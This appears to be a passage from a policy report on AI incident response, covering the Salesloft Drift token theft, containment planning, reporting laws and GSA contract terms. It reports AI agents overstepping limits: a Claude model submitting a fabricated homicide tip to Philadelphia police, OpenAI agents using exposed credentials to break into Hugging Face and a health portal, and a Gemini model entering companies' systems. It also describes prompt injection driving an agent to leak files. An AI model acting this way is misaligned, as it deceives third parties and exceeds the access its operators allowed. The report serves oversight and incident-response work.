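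For the next week, the response concentrated on Salesforce. On 26 August, Larsen and colleagues reported Salesloft's view that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, they found that the attackers had also used Drift Email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Those tokens had stayed valid for another 19 days. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that the Drift Email connection had exposed one of its email accounts, which a check of Salesforce alone would have missed.

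Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally, but customers had to revoke API keys themselves at each connected service. Drift's settings page listed a customer's connections, but Salesloft took Drift offline at 6 a.m. Eastern Time on 5 September. After that, a customer without its own list presumably had none to consult.

Drift's chatbot disappeared from customers' websites until Salesloft restored it on 16 September. Connections to other products took longer to restore. Salesloft's main product also lost its connection to Salesforce from 28 August to 7 September, according to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). Sales staff could still make calls and send emails, but the product no longer recorded them in Salesforce or imported new records from it. Sales forecasts became inaccessible or out of date.

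Revoking Drift's tokens did not invalidate the passwords and keys in the stolen records. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni explained in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) that these stay valid until each customer changes them. In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and an extortion demand. The security news site BleepingComputer reported that the attackers had used data from the Drift theft.

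### If an agent had held the tokens

People using ordinary software misused the access to Drift's customers. Larsen said that the attackers used a Python program to automate the theft from each organisation, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Drift's own AI had no known part in the theft. The attackers wanted the tokens Drift held, which a product without AI could also have held. The case is therefore good evidence about revoking access, but only indirect evidence about AI agents.

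An autonomous agent could have spread further before 20 August. The attackers copied the records first and searched them for credentials afterwards, whereas an agent could read a support case, find a cloud key and try it in the next call. Revoking the Drift token would then no longer stop it. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent pursuing a broad goal may pick up forgotten credentials to extend its access. OpenAI's agents did much the same in July 2026, when they found exposed logins for Hugging Face.

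Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so Salesloft could tell customers to treat any other address as suspicious. A customer that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses could have blocked a thief using it from elsewhere. Neither measure would work if the shop's own agent misbehaved after reading a planted instruction, because the agent would connect from its usual server with its own token.

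The shop could shut down its own agent, which would give it one advantage over Drift's customers, because nobody at Salesloft could switch off the attackers' computers. But it would still have to revoke the agent's tokens, in case the agent had stored copies elsewhere or passed them to another agent.

### An owner for every key

Saul wants organisations to keep an up-to-date inventory of every identity that their AI systems create. Each entry should list what the identity may do, how it normally behaves, the business function it supports, and a human owner who understands both the technology and the business. The entry for the shop's email token might record that it can read and send customer email, normally handles about 2,000 conversations a day, supports refunds and complaints, is owned by the head of customer service, and can be revoked through the mail provider's administration page.

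On 11 June 2026, attackers broke into Klue, which sells market research software, using a long-unused credential that someone had created for an abandoned prototype. They then added code that collected the tokens connecting customers to Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other services, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). If an inventory had listed that credential with a named owner, the owner would have had a reason to delete it when work on the prototype ended.

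An inventory would have shown Drift's customers what to revoke, though it could not have prevented the theft from Salesloft. The security company Sophos stated in *Salesloft Drift Security Incident* (2025), a notice dated 3 September, that it had never connected Drift directly to Salesforce. It was replacing every secret related to Drift and had asked three suppliers whether the theft affected them. Two had confirmed that it didn't, and one had not yet answered. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had removed Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts from Salesforce.

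Keeping such a list is harder with AI agents, because a company may start an agent for a single task and stop it minutes later. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that the agent's credentials should be equally short-lived. A spreadsheet updated monthly would miss most of these credentials, so the software that creates them would also have to record them.

If three agents share a token, the shop can't stop one without stopping all three, and the mail log won't show which of them sent the file. In October 2026, NIST published ten principles under which each agent has its own identity and minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

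The inventory should also lead to a revocation plan that sets out who cancels each identity, how they do it and how they confirm that it worked. Saul wants organisations to test these plans, giving priority to the functions that matter most to the business. The shop could revoke the email token at a quiet hour and have a script try it every minute until the mail server rejects it. If that takes 40 minutes, the team knows it needs a faster way to block the agent, such as a rule on the mail server. The test might also show the shop, before an attack, that the warehouse uses the same token to send delivery notices.

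### When containment does more damage than the attack

Saul warns that stopping an agent without a prepared plan can leave wrong records in the systems that depend on it. Suppose the shop's agent handles a refund by paying the customer, marking the order as refunded and telling the warehouse to expect the goods. If the shop cuts the agent off after the first step, the order won't be marked as refunded, and an employee may refund it again. If 40 refunds of $50 were at that stage, the shop could lose $2,000 in duplicate payments while trying to stop a leak.

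Salesforce's decision on 28 August to disconnect all of Salesloft's products is a real example of harmful containment, though people had time to consider it. Salesloft said at the time that there was no sign of malicious activity in its products other than Drift, and Mandiant later found evidence of only limited reconnaissance there. The attackers had probably taken nothing from companies that used Salesloft's main product but not Drift, so most of the harm to those companies came from losing their connection to Salesforce for ten days.

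Salesforce still had good reason to act. The attackers had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account for months, and Google had just found that the theft reached beyond Salesforce. Leaving the connections open could have exposed many more customers if Salesloft's main product had turned out to be compromised too.

Saul's remedy is to prepare a decision tree for each part of an AI system. It sets out what that part does for the business, the ways to contain it, the cost of each, and who has the authority to accept that cost. The shop's tree for a leaking agent might include these options:

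| Action | What it stops | Cost to the shop | Who may approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove permission to attach files | Further attachments | Customers wait for documents | Anyone on call |
| Require a person to approve each email | Any leak the person notices | Slower replies | Anyone on call |
| Revoke all the agent's tokens | All its work, once the tokens stop working | Staff take over 2,000 conversations a day | Head of customer service |
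| Disconnect the customer database | All access to customer files | The website stops taking orders | Chief executive |

The first option is authorization-scoped containment, since it removes one permission and leaves the agent running. It causes little enough disruption that the shop can use it on a suspicion, but it depends on how the shop set up permissions much earlier. If a single permission covers everything in the mailbox, the shop can't remove access to attachments alone. Fisher and Galluzzo describe newer standards that allow finer permissions, but note that broad access remains common.

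A narrow restriction can also fail to stop the problem. If the agent could no longer attach files, it might still follow a planted instruction to send a customer's details by pasting them into the body of an email. The shop could start with the narrow restriction and let the person on call revoke all of the agent's access if another suspicious message goes out.

In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that its AI agents would ask for confirmation before actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. This is sensible for rare and serious actions, but Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Approving 2,000 emails a day at 15 seconds each would take someone at the shop more than eight hours, and they could easily miss the leak late in the day.

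Saul also wants the engineers who build the models and the managers who depend on them to rehearse these decisions together. The security team may not know that revoking a token will stop refunds. The managers know what an hour without refunds costs but may not know that a narrower restriction exists.

### A plan before the agent starts work

Brennen wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan has to last until investigators find the cause of an incident, which took weeks in the Drift case, though that was not an AI failure. Salesloft announced the break-in to its GitHub account 17 days after the first token revocation, and Mandiant finished its investigation 24 days after the announcement.

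Turning off the shop's agent for an afternoon is easy, but at 2,000 conversations a day, a three-week shutdown would leave staff with 42,000 to handle. The shop would need either enough staff to handle them or a restricted version of the agent that could safely answer simple questions. It would also need a fallback in case another company decided on the shutdown, as Salesforce did. Salesloft, for instance, showed its customers how to import contacts from a file while the connection was down.

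Brennen also wants an organisation's wider policy on AI incidents to say when to watch a suspicious system and when to stop it. Watching may reveal what an attacker wants or which other accounts are involved, but an agent working at the earlier rate makes another 30 calls every minute. If the agent can send customers' files, the shop should probably stop the sending first and study the records afterwards. The shop can watch for longer if the agent has only started giving odd answers about opening hours.

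The length of each AI system's plan can depend on what the system can do. The plan for a chatbot with no access to accounts or files may need only the name of the person who can switch it off. The shop's agent needs a longer plan, including a test for deciding when to restart it. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA advise AI developers to confirm containment before agents resume, according to ExecutiveGov. OpenAI's hasty restart in July supports this advice. Before the shop restores its agent's permissions, it should check that the old tokens no longer work. It should also resend the stranger's complaint to the agent many times, in a copy of the system that can't send real email.

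## Reporting: the false tip to Philadelphia police

Once the shop has stopped its agent, it has to decide whom to tell. The customer whose file went astray, the model's developer, a regulator and other shops using the same agent would all want to know, but each needs different details. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop wanted common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, coordinated ways to share information, and consistent terms for classifying what happened.

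The shop would have many places to send a report. McGregor counted about 23 organisations in incident reporting, 19 industry groups that exchange security information, 16 in threat intelligence and 7 that track AI or algorithmic incidents. With the other types McGregor listed, the total passes 100. McGregor would keep many databases for many purposes but have them all share their data. Sharing is hard when the same event is classed as a malfunction in one database and a vulnerability in another, with different facts recorded in each.

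### Sharing, reporting and response

The table applies the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response to the shop's leak.

| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Who is involved | The shop's leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning and prevention | Continuous | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in all directions | The vendor warns other vendors about the hidden line |
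| Incident reporting | Oversight | After an incident, within a set period | Usually a company notifying an authority | The shop notifies a privacy regulator |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Internal teams and affected parties | The shop stops the agent and tells the customer |

Under this scheme, telling a victim is part of the response, so a company could meet every reporting duty without doing so. It could also warn all its competitors without telling the regulator or the victim.

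The Forum runs its own sharing channel for frontier developers, those building the most advanced models. It covers exploitable flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In July 2026 an Anthropic model caused an accident that doesn't fit any of these categories well, because it involved no attacker and did little damage.

### A witness who did not exist

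Anthropic, which makes Claude, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They did not mention forms, according to Anthropic's report of 9 October, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes at length.

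One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police ask the public for help with real killings. The model wrote in the tip form that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The tip went into spam and never reached investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) notes that officials did not explain why. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the department also normally requires a person to review every tip. An anonymous tip with no description gives a detective little to follow up, so even if it had got through, it would most likely have wasted only some hours of work.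 But a model capable of this could invent hundreds of witnesses, some of them more convincing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the tip | 0 |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests | 5 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
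| 8 October | The company and the police meet | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police issue a statement | 83 |

The police date the notice to 7 October, but according to a note in Anthropic's report, the company shared the finding on 8 October, after completing its technical review. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports a notice on 7 October and a meeting the next day, so Anthropic may be giving the date of the meeting.

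In July, five days after the tip, Anthropic was already reviewing transcripts of its hacking tests. It stopped all those tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet. The review probably did not cover filling in web pages, which was not a hacking test. Anthropic found the tip only when it reviewed a wider set of records, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*.

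The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was closer to three months, and nearly 90% of it passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. The remaining nine days are harder to excuse, because on 28 September Anthropic had a transcript with the website's address and the text of the tip, which was all the police needed to find the tip. A complete technical review could have followed.

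The police had held the tip in their records since July. They did not know where it came from until Anthropic told them, and then found it marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Hugging Face could detect a break-in from its own logs, but nothing in the tip's text showed that a machine had written it. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet, probably nobody else would have found out.

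### Three reporting laws

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that make AI developers report certain incidents.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
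| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same incidents as in California | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Original start date 2 August 2026 |

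SB 53 was the only one of the three in force on 18 July, and the tip falls well outside it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic has not published the figure for Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Even if Haiku is over the threshold, a critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
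- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police rather than Anthropic. If officers had acted on the tip and injured an innocent man while arresting him, the third category might have applied, but lawyers could argue at length over whether a model is out of control when it submits a form that its instructions did not forbid.

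New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that came slightly closer to covering the false tip. Its list of safety incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. But the behaviour had to be demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and inventing one witness does not meet that standard. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's.

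In Europe, the tip would not have to be reported either, but for different reasons. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as software that helps police judge the reliability of evidence. A general-purpose model filling in web forms is not on the list, even if it sends the police false evidence. The incident must also happen in the EU and lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The tip also came two weeks before the original start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses.

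The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but the same harms count as serious. Centrum.cz similarly concludes that Anthropic's delay would not necessarily have broken the European rules.

Ordinary criminal law doesn't fit this case any better. Pennsylvania makes it an offence for "a person" to knowingly give false reports to law enforcement (CNA, *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*, 2026). The model is not a person, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

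The closest match is a set of non-binding practices for AI training and evaluation, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published a week after Anthropic's report. The agencies ask developers to share control incidents and near misses with two federal centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. They also recommend giving details to the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA. TechRadar adds that Practice 8.1 calls for the developer to notify the affected party. Philadelphia wanted that notification, but none of the three laws would have required it here.

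The tip seems to count as a control incident, though this is debatable. The agencies' examples include "initiating unauthorized communications with external parties", as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports. The definition also includes implicit policies, and any operator would expect an agent not to lie to homicide detectives. But Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on random pages and had not ruled out forms, so in a sense it had authorised the tip. A company that preferred not to report such a case could conclude in good faith that it was not a control incident.

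### A deadline that starts at discovery

Under all three laws, the deadline for notice runs from when the developer learns of the incident. The deadlines therefore limit how long a victim waits for notice after discovery, but not how long discovery takes. If they had applied to the false tip, with notice going to the police, they would have run only from when the developer learned of the tip.

| Deadline after discovery | Latest date for notice | Days since the tip |
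|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 29 September | 73 |
| 72 hours | 1 October | 75 |
| 15 days | 13 October | 87 |
| No deadline (what happened) | 7 October | 81 |

Anthropic would have met California's ordinary 15-day deadline with six days to spare, but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by six days. Even a one-hour deadline would have left the police uninformed for 72 days. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would bring notice forward by at most 12 days, while weekly transcript checks by the developer would have brought it forward by about two months.

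A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives companies a weak incentive not to look for incidents. If a developer never reviews its old transcripts, it won't discover the incidents in them, and the deadline for reporting those incidents never starts. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no deadline for finding them.

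Victims also lose evidence when incidents are discovered late. TechRadar notes that organisations often keep logs for 90 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents broke into a government health portal. An organisation with 90-day logs would have nine days left to save its record of the event if it found out after 81 days, and six if it found out after 84. Google took about four months to confirm that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, and such logs would have been gone by then.

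Anthropic could have found the tip sooner, without reading every transcript, by keeping a separate list of every form its agents submitted to an outside website, with the address and the text. The list would have been far shorter than the transcripts, and someone who saw a police department on it would probably have looked further. Agents could also identify themselves and their operator on each form so that recipients can complain, which would have let the police alert the operator in July.

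Anthropic took the more drastic step of cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, not only the cybersecurity ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company says it will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that blocked every case in the company's report when it tested them. Catching cases the designers have not already seen is a harder test for these tools, as it is for OpenAI's improved monitor.

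### Thirty-six boxes to fill in

The draft standard that Garris presented, ISO/IEC 25870, covers the format of a report. In spring 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, asked the international committee on AI standards to turn the OECD's reporting framework into a standard. The framework had 29 data elements, the items of information that a report should contain. By May 2026, the draft had 36.

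The elements fall into five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and other matters. The incident category is the largest and describes the harm. For the Philadelphia tip, the administrative information might include the date of the report and Anthropic's contact details. The incident category would include the time of the tip, the website and the people affected, and the AI system category would include the model's name and version. The analysis might note that the instructions did not mention forms. Garris describes the set as "minimally sufficient", so an organisation could collect more.

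A shared reporting format would have made this case easier to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic reported the date of the tip and the wording of the instructions, while OpenAI reported alerts and response times. If both had filled in the same fields, a researcher could check whether agents cause more trouble when they have live internet access, without first working out which facts each company left out.

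Garris's team is also comparing the draft with other reporting schemes, including those for medical devices, consumer products and software vulnerabilities, and with SB 53 and the EU AI Act. How well the draft fits with existing rules could matter more to companies than the number of fields. A hospital whose AI diagnostic tool fails may already have to report the failure to a medical regulator, and would rather add a few details about the AI than write a second report. The team also wants to stay compatible with the OECD's framework so that older records remain usable.

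The draft doesn't specify when an organisation should report, who should do it, who should receive the report, or who should run the reporting system and how. Anthropic could have filled in all 36 fields on 28 September and still had no instruction to send them to Philadelphia. Those are questions for a legislature or a regulator, and a standards committee is probably right to avoid them. As a result, the standard can solve the format problem without resolving the argument about duties.

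Work on the common format began in July 2025, and in May 2026 the text was still a working draft, the first of five stages. The target date is 19 October 2027. Organisations that want a common format before then could use the OECD's 29 elements, since the drafters intend to keep theirs compatible with them.

### What 6,173 reports can count

The AI Incident Database, which McGregor directs, started as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Anyone can submit a report. People review the submissions, and both people and software classify them. A report is usually a news article, and several can describe the same incident, so the database has far fewer incidents than reports. For example, ABC News, the Associated Press, CNA and many others all published articles about the false tip.

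The database depends on somebody making an incident public. Until 9 October, no journalist could have written about the tip, and anyone counting the incidents of July 2026 in August or September would have missed it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which McGregor wrote with seven colleagues, is about this kind of problem. In nowcasting, health agencies use late and incomplete records to estimate how many people are ill today. McGregor wants to build similar measures for AI.

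The count also depends on exposure, meaning how much people use the systems. The number of reports in a year is roughly the number of uses, multiplied by the chance of harm per use, multiplied by the share of harms that somebody reports. Any of the three can change the total. An invented example shows how misleading this can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by AI agents | 10 million | 30 million |
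| Chance of harm per task | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 150 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 30 |

Reports triple although the agents have become twice as safe. A journalist who saw only the bottom row would reasonably conclude that the agents had become less safe. A new reporting law would raise the share of accidents reported, so it could at first create an apparent surge in AI accidents.

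Exact figures are not always necessary. McGregor described a second project, in which Isaak Mengesha and colleagues look only at whether harm and exposure are each rising or falling. If harm falls while use grows, the technology must be getting safer per use. If both grow, which seems to be the usual case with AI agents, researchers need to know which is growing faster.

Companies hold most of the figures on how many chances a model had to fail. Anthropic, for example, knows how many web pages Haiku 4.5 visited in its test. One false tip in 1,000 pages would suggest that the model invents testimony readily, while one in 10 million would be closer to a freak result. Incident reports would be much more useful if the form included a field for the number of runs as well as a description of the failure.

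### Should reporting be compulsory?

Turri argued for a mandatory repository under federal oversight. It would rely on first-hand reports instead of press accounts, and officials could check and investigate those reports. Turri also proposed a channel for anonymous submissions, so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear of the consequences. A register of AI systems, compiled before any incident, would let investigators link an incident to the system's history.

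The Philadelphia case supports the first of these proposals. Anthropic chose to disclose the tip and deserves some credit for that, but the public depends on the company making that choice each time. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, who used to head NIST's AI centre and now works at the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the disclosure and said it underlined the need for credible outside verification. Anthropic declined to name most of the organisations affected by the other actions in its report, citing security and the organisations' requests. It says it notified each government agency involved, but outsiders cannot check most of this.

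The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The concern is real, though the forum has an obvious interest in lighter rules. OpenAI took weeks to establish why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a confident explanation after three days might well have been wrong. Anthropic says its view of its own cases may still change.

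But victims seldom need an explanation in the first notice. The EU lets a provider send an incomplete initial report and finish it later, and California lets developers amend theirs. A rule could require the bare facts within 72 hours and the cause once the company knows it. The first notice about the false tip would have taken one paragraph. This answers most of the Forum's objection, though companies would still have to send early reports about events that turn out to be harmless.

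The Forum's other two warnings are more convincing. First, if telling a competitor about a weakness can accidentally create a duty to report it, company lawyers will tell engineers not to share weaknesses. Second, a government that receives reports needs people who can act on them. An official who learned on 28 September that a model had sent a false tip could have done little except telephone the Philadelphia police. That call would still have been useful, but someone has to be responsible for making it.

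A frank account of a failure could become evidence in a lawsuit, so the tension McGregor described between safety records and legal liability affects both compulsory and voluntary schemes. Turri's anonymous channel protects the engineer who writes the report better than the company it concerns. It may protect neither when the event is distinctive. Anyone reading a report about a false tip to a police website about murders would know it concerned Anthropic as soon as the police issued their statement.

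Aviation, one of Turri's models, uses both approaches. Airlines in the US must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots and mechanics can report lesser events through NASA's confidential reporting system. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days. US law also bars the use of the Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although the facts its investigators collect can still be used.

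A similar division would suit AI fairly well. A short notice could be compulsory whenever an agent acts without permission on someone else's system, however small the harm, because the system's owner may have no other way to learn of it. Near misses inside a company could be reported through a confidential voluntary channel, where detail matters more than speed. The drawback is that officials would receive many trivial notices, and the false tip would have been one of them.

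According to ExecutiveGov, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI but would have no power to regulate. A board limited to major incidents would probably not have examined the false tip to Philadelphia police. The city's administration plans to explore new protections at the local, state and federal levels.

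McGregor pointed out that governments use AI so widely that they have their own interest in collecting reports of accidents and malfunctions. A federal agency could also start by logging failures in the systems it runs, without waiting for a law on private companies, and could use its contracts to require suppliers to report failures. That would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because the model sent them the false tip during a test unrelated to anything the city had bought.

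## Vendor contracts: what federal AI purchasing terms require

A contract can require a supplier to report failures and keep records even where no law does. Organisations that use AI often need such a contract because another company may hold the evidence. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop noted that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records, documentation and means of repair. They also thought that the channels through which governments and companies buy AI may limit access to information during an incident.

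Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents, commitments on evidence and clear lines of communication. Most vendors would agree to all four in general terms, so a customer's protection depends on the details.

### One chatbot and four organisations

Suppose a federal benefits agency uses a chatbot that answers claimants' questions and can look up their files. The agency ordered it from a reseller. The reseller buys the service from a cloud host, and the host licenses the model from its developer. The chatbot then sends a claimant someone else's file.

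| Organisation | Has a contract with | Records it probably holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Reseller | Claimants' files, its own access logs, its instructions to the chatbot | Warn the victim; block the chatbot from the files |
| Reseller | Agency and cloud host | Orders, account details, support tickets | Pass on requests |
| Cloud host | Reseller and developer | Prompts, answers, tool calls, settings, the model version in use | Stop the service; suspend the deletion of logs |
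| Developer | Cloud host | Training and test records, known weaknesses, reports from other customers | Repair or replace the model |

The agency's only contract is with the reseller, which holds the least useful records. To find out which model version produced a particular answer, the agency asks the reseller, which opens a support ticket with the host. The host may then have to ask the developer. If the reseller never obtained a right to the host's logs, it can't pass that right on to the agency. The agency may have a good claim against the reseller for breach of contract, but the host may have deleted the logs by the time it is resolved.

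Purchases vary, and the chain has two fewer links when a developer hosts its own model and sells it directly. The agency's staff may also have accepted the host's standard terms when they set up the account. That would give the agency a direct contract with the host, though on terms written by the host's lawyers.

### What a usable clause specifies

The table gives an example of each term for the chatbot. The periods are illustrative.

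| Term | Trigger | Deadline | Records and retention | Duties of subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Any suspected attack or harmful malfunction | 24 hours for the basic facts, then daily updates | Time, data affected, model version | Host and developer notify the agency directly |
| Evidence | An incident notice, or the agency's request | Stop deletion within 4 hours; deliver copies within 5 days | Prompts, answers, tool calls and settings; 90 days routinely, and after an incident until the agency releases them | Host and developer stop deletion too |
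| Audit | Once a year, and after any serious incident | Access within 10 working days | Logs of this service, test results, records of repairs | The agency or an independent auditor may inspect the host |
| Named contacts | Any suspected incident, at any hour | An answer within 30 minutes | Names, deputies and phone numbers, tested every three months | The list includes someone at the host who can stop the service |

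A vaguer notice clause might require the vendor to "promptly" report "security incidents". The host could reasonably decide that a chatbot confusing two claimants is a malfunction, not a security incident, and report nothing. A precise deadline can also fail if it restarts with each company in the chain. Suppose each company has 72 hours after learning of an incident to notify the next. If the developer discovers a weakness on day 0, the host may hear on day 3, the reseller on day 6 and the agency on day 9. If the developer had to notify the agency directly within 24 hours, the agency would hear by day 1, eight days sooner.

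A promise to preserve "relevant records" leaves the vendor to decide what is relevant. The clause should set a routine retention period and require the vendor to stop deleting records after an incident. The customer also needs a right to receive copies, since the vendor could otherwise keep the records without sharing them.

If an audit clause promises only "reasonable assurance", the vendor may offer last year's security certificate. That may help the agency choose a supplier, but it won't show why a particular email was sent. A vague contact clause usually gives only the address of a support desk. On a Saturday night, the agency's message could wait behind other customers' billing questions and be read only by staff who lack the authority to stop the chatbot.

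### The federal clause and its status

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs standing contracts from which other federal agencies order goods and services. On 28 September 2026, it issued a contract clause for buying systems based on large language models. GSA had released a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a second in June.

The final clause took effect on 19 October, two weeks before NIST published IR 8621. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause is a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that its staff can use before formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. Formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment.

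The clause applies to new GSA solicitations. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, may also add it to existing contracts. Under a GSA memorandum (2026), changing an existing contract requires "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something of value in return. An agency with an older contract may therefore have to pay for better terms.

The clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The benefits chatbot meets both conditions. But if the agency hires a company to process appeals, and the company's staff use their own AI tool to summarise claimants' letters, the clause generally excludes that tool as long as the government isn't buying or using it. Other contractual duties to protect government information still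 apply, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), but any right the agency has to notice or evidence would have to come from those duties.

### Vendors' objections

In March, GSA proposed making the main contractor responsible for every service provider's compliance, including providers that had not signed the contract. In the June draft, it tried to cover those companies with four standard sets of terms, one each for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) notes that some of these companies might not be party to the main contract.

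BSA, a software industry group, argued that service providers would probably be unable to comply and should be exempt unless they build and run custom systems for the government. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed some of GSA's revisions but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download such a model, so a reseller may be using one without having dealt with its developer. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major complaints about the June draft. Their objections included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the rules on political neutrality.

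GSA made several concessions. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. An Nvidia executive had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors and can show compliance partly through signed statements from them.

Having duties follow the data makes sense for preventing leaks, since a company that never receives claimants' files can't lose them, but it works less well for malfunctions. If the cloud host runs the benefits chatbot on its own machines, the model's developer may never see any government data. It may still be the only company that knows of a fault in that version of the model, perhaps because another customer reported it. The final clause doesn't require anyone to place the developer under a duty to warn the agency.

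GSA kept the rule that its clause overrides contractors' commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). This protects an agency whose staff clicked "accept" on a host's standard terms. But a reseller that agrees to the government's terms while still bound by the host's may have promised something it can't deliver. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) made this criticism of the June draft, and the final version doesn't fix the problem. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that former critics were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

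### How the clause compares with what participants wanted

The clause is strongest on incident reporting. A contractor must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovery, then send daily updates until it is resolved. Under the March draft, the first notice was to include what the contractor knew about the nature of the incident, the data affected, the steps taken so far, the time needed to fix it and the measures to prevent a repeat. Contractors that already report to federal cybersecurity authorities can send the contracting officer the same report at the same time, if it contains substantially the same information.

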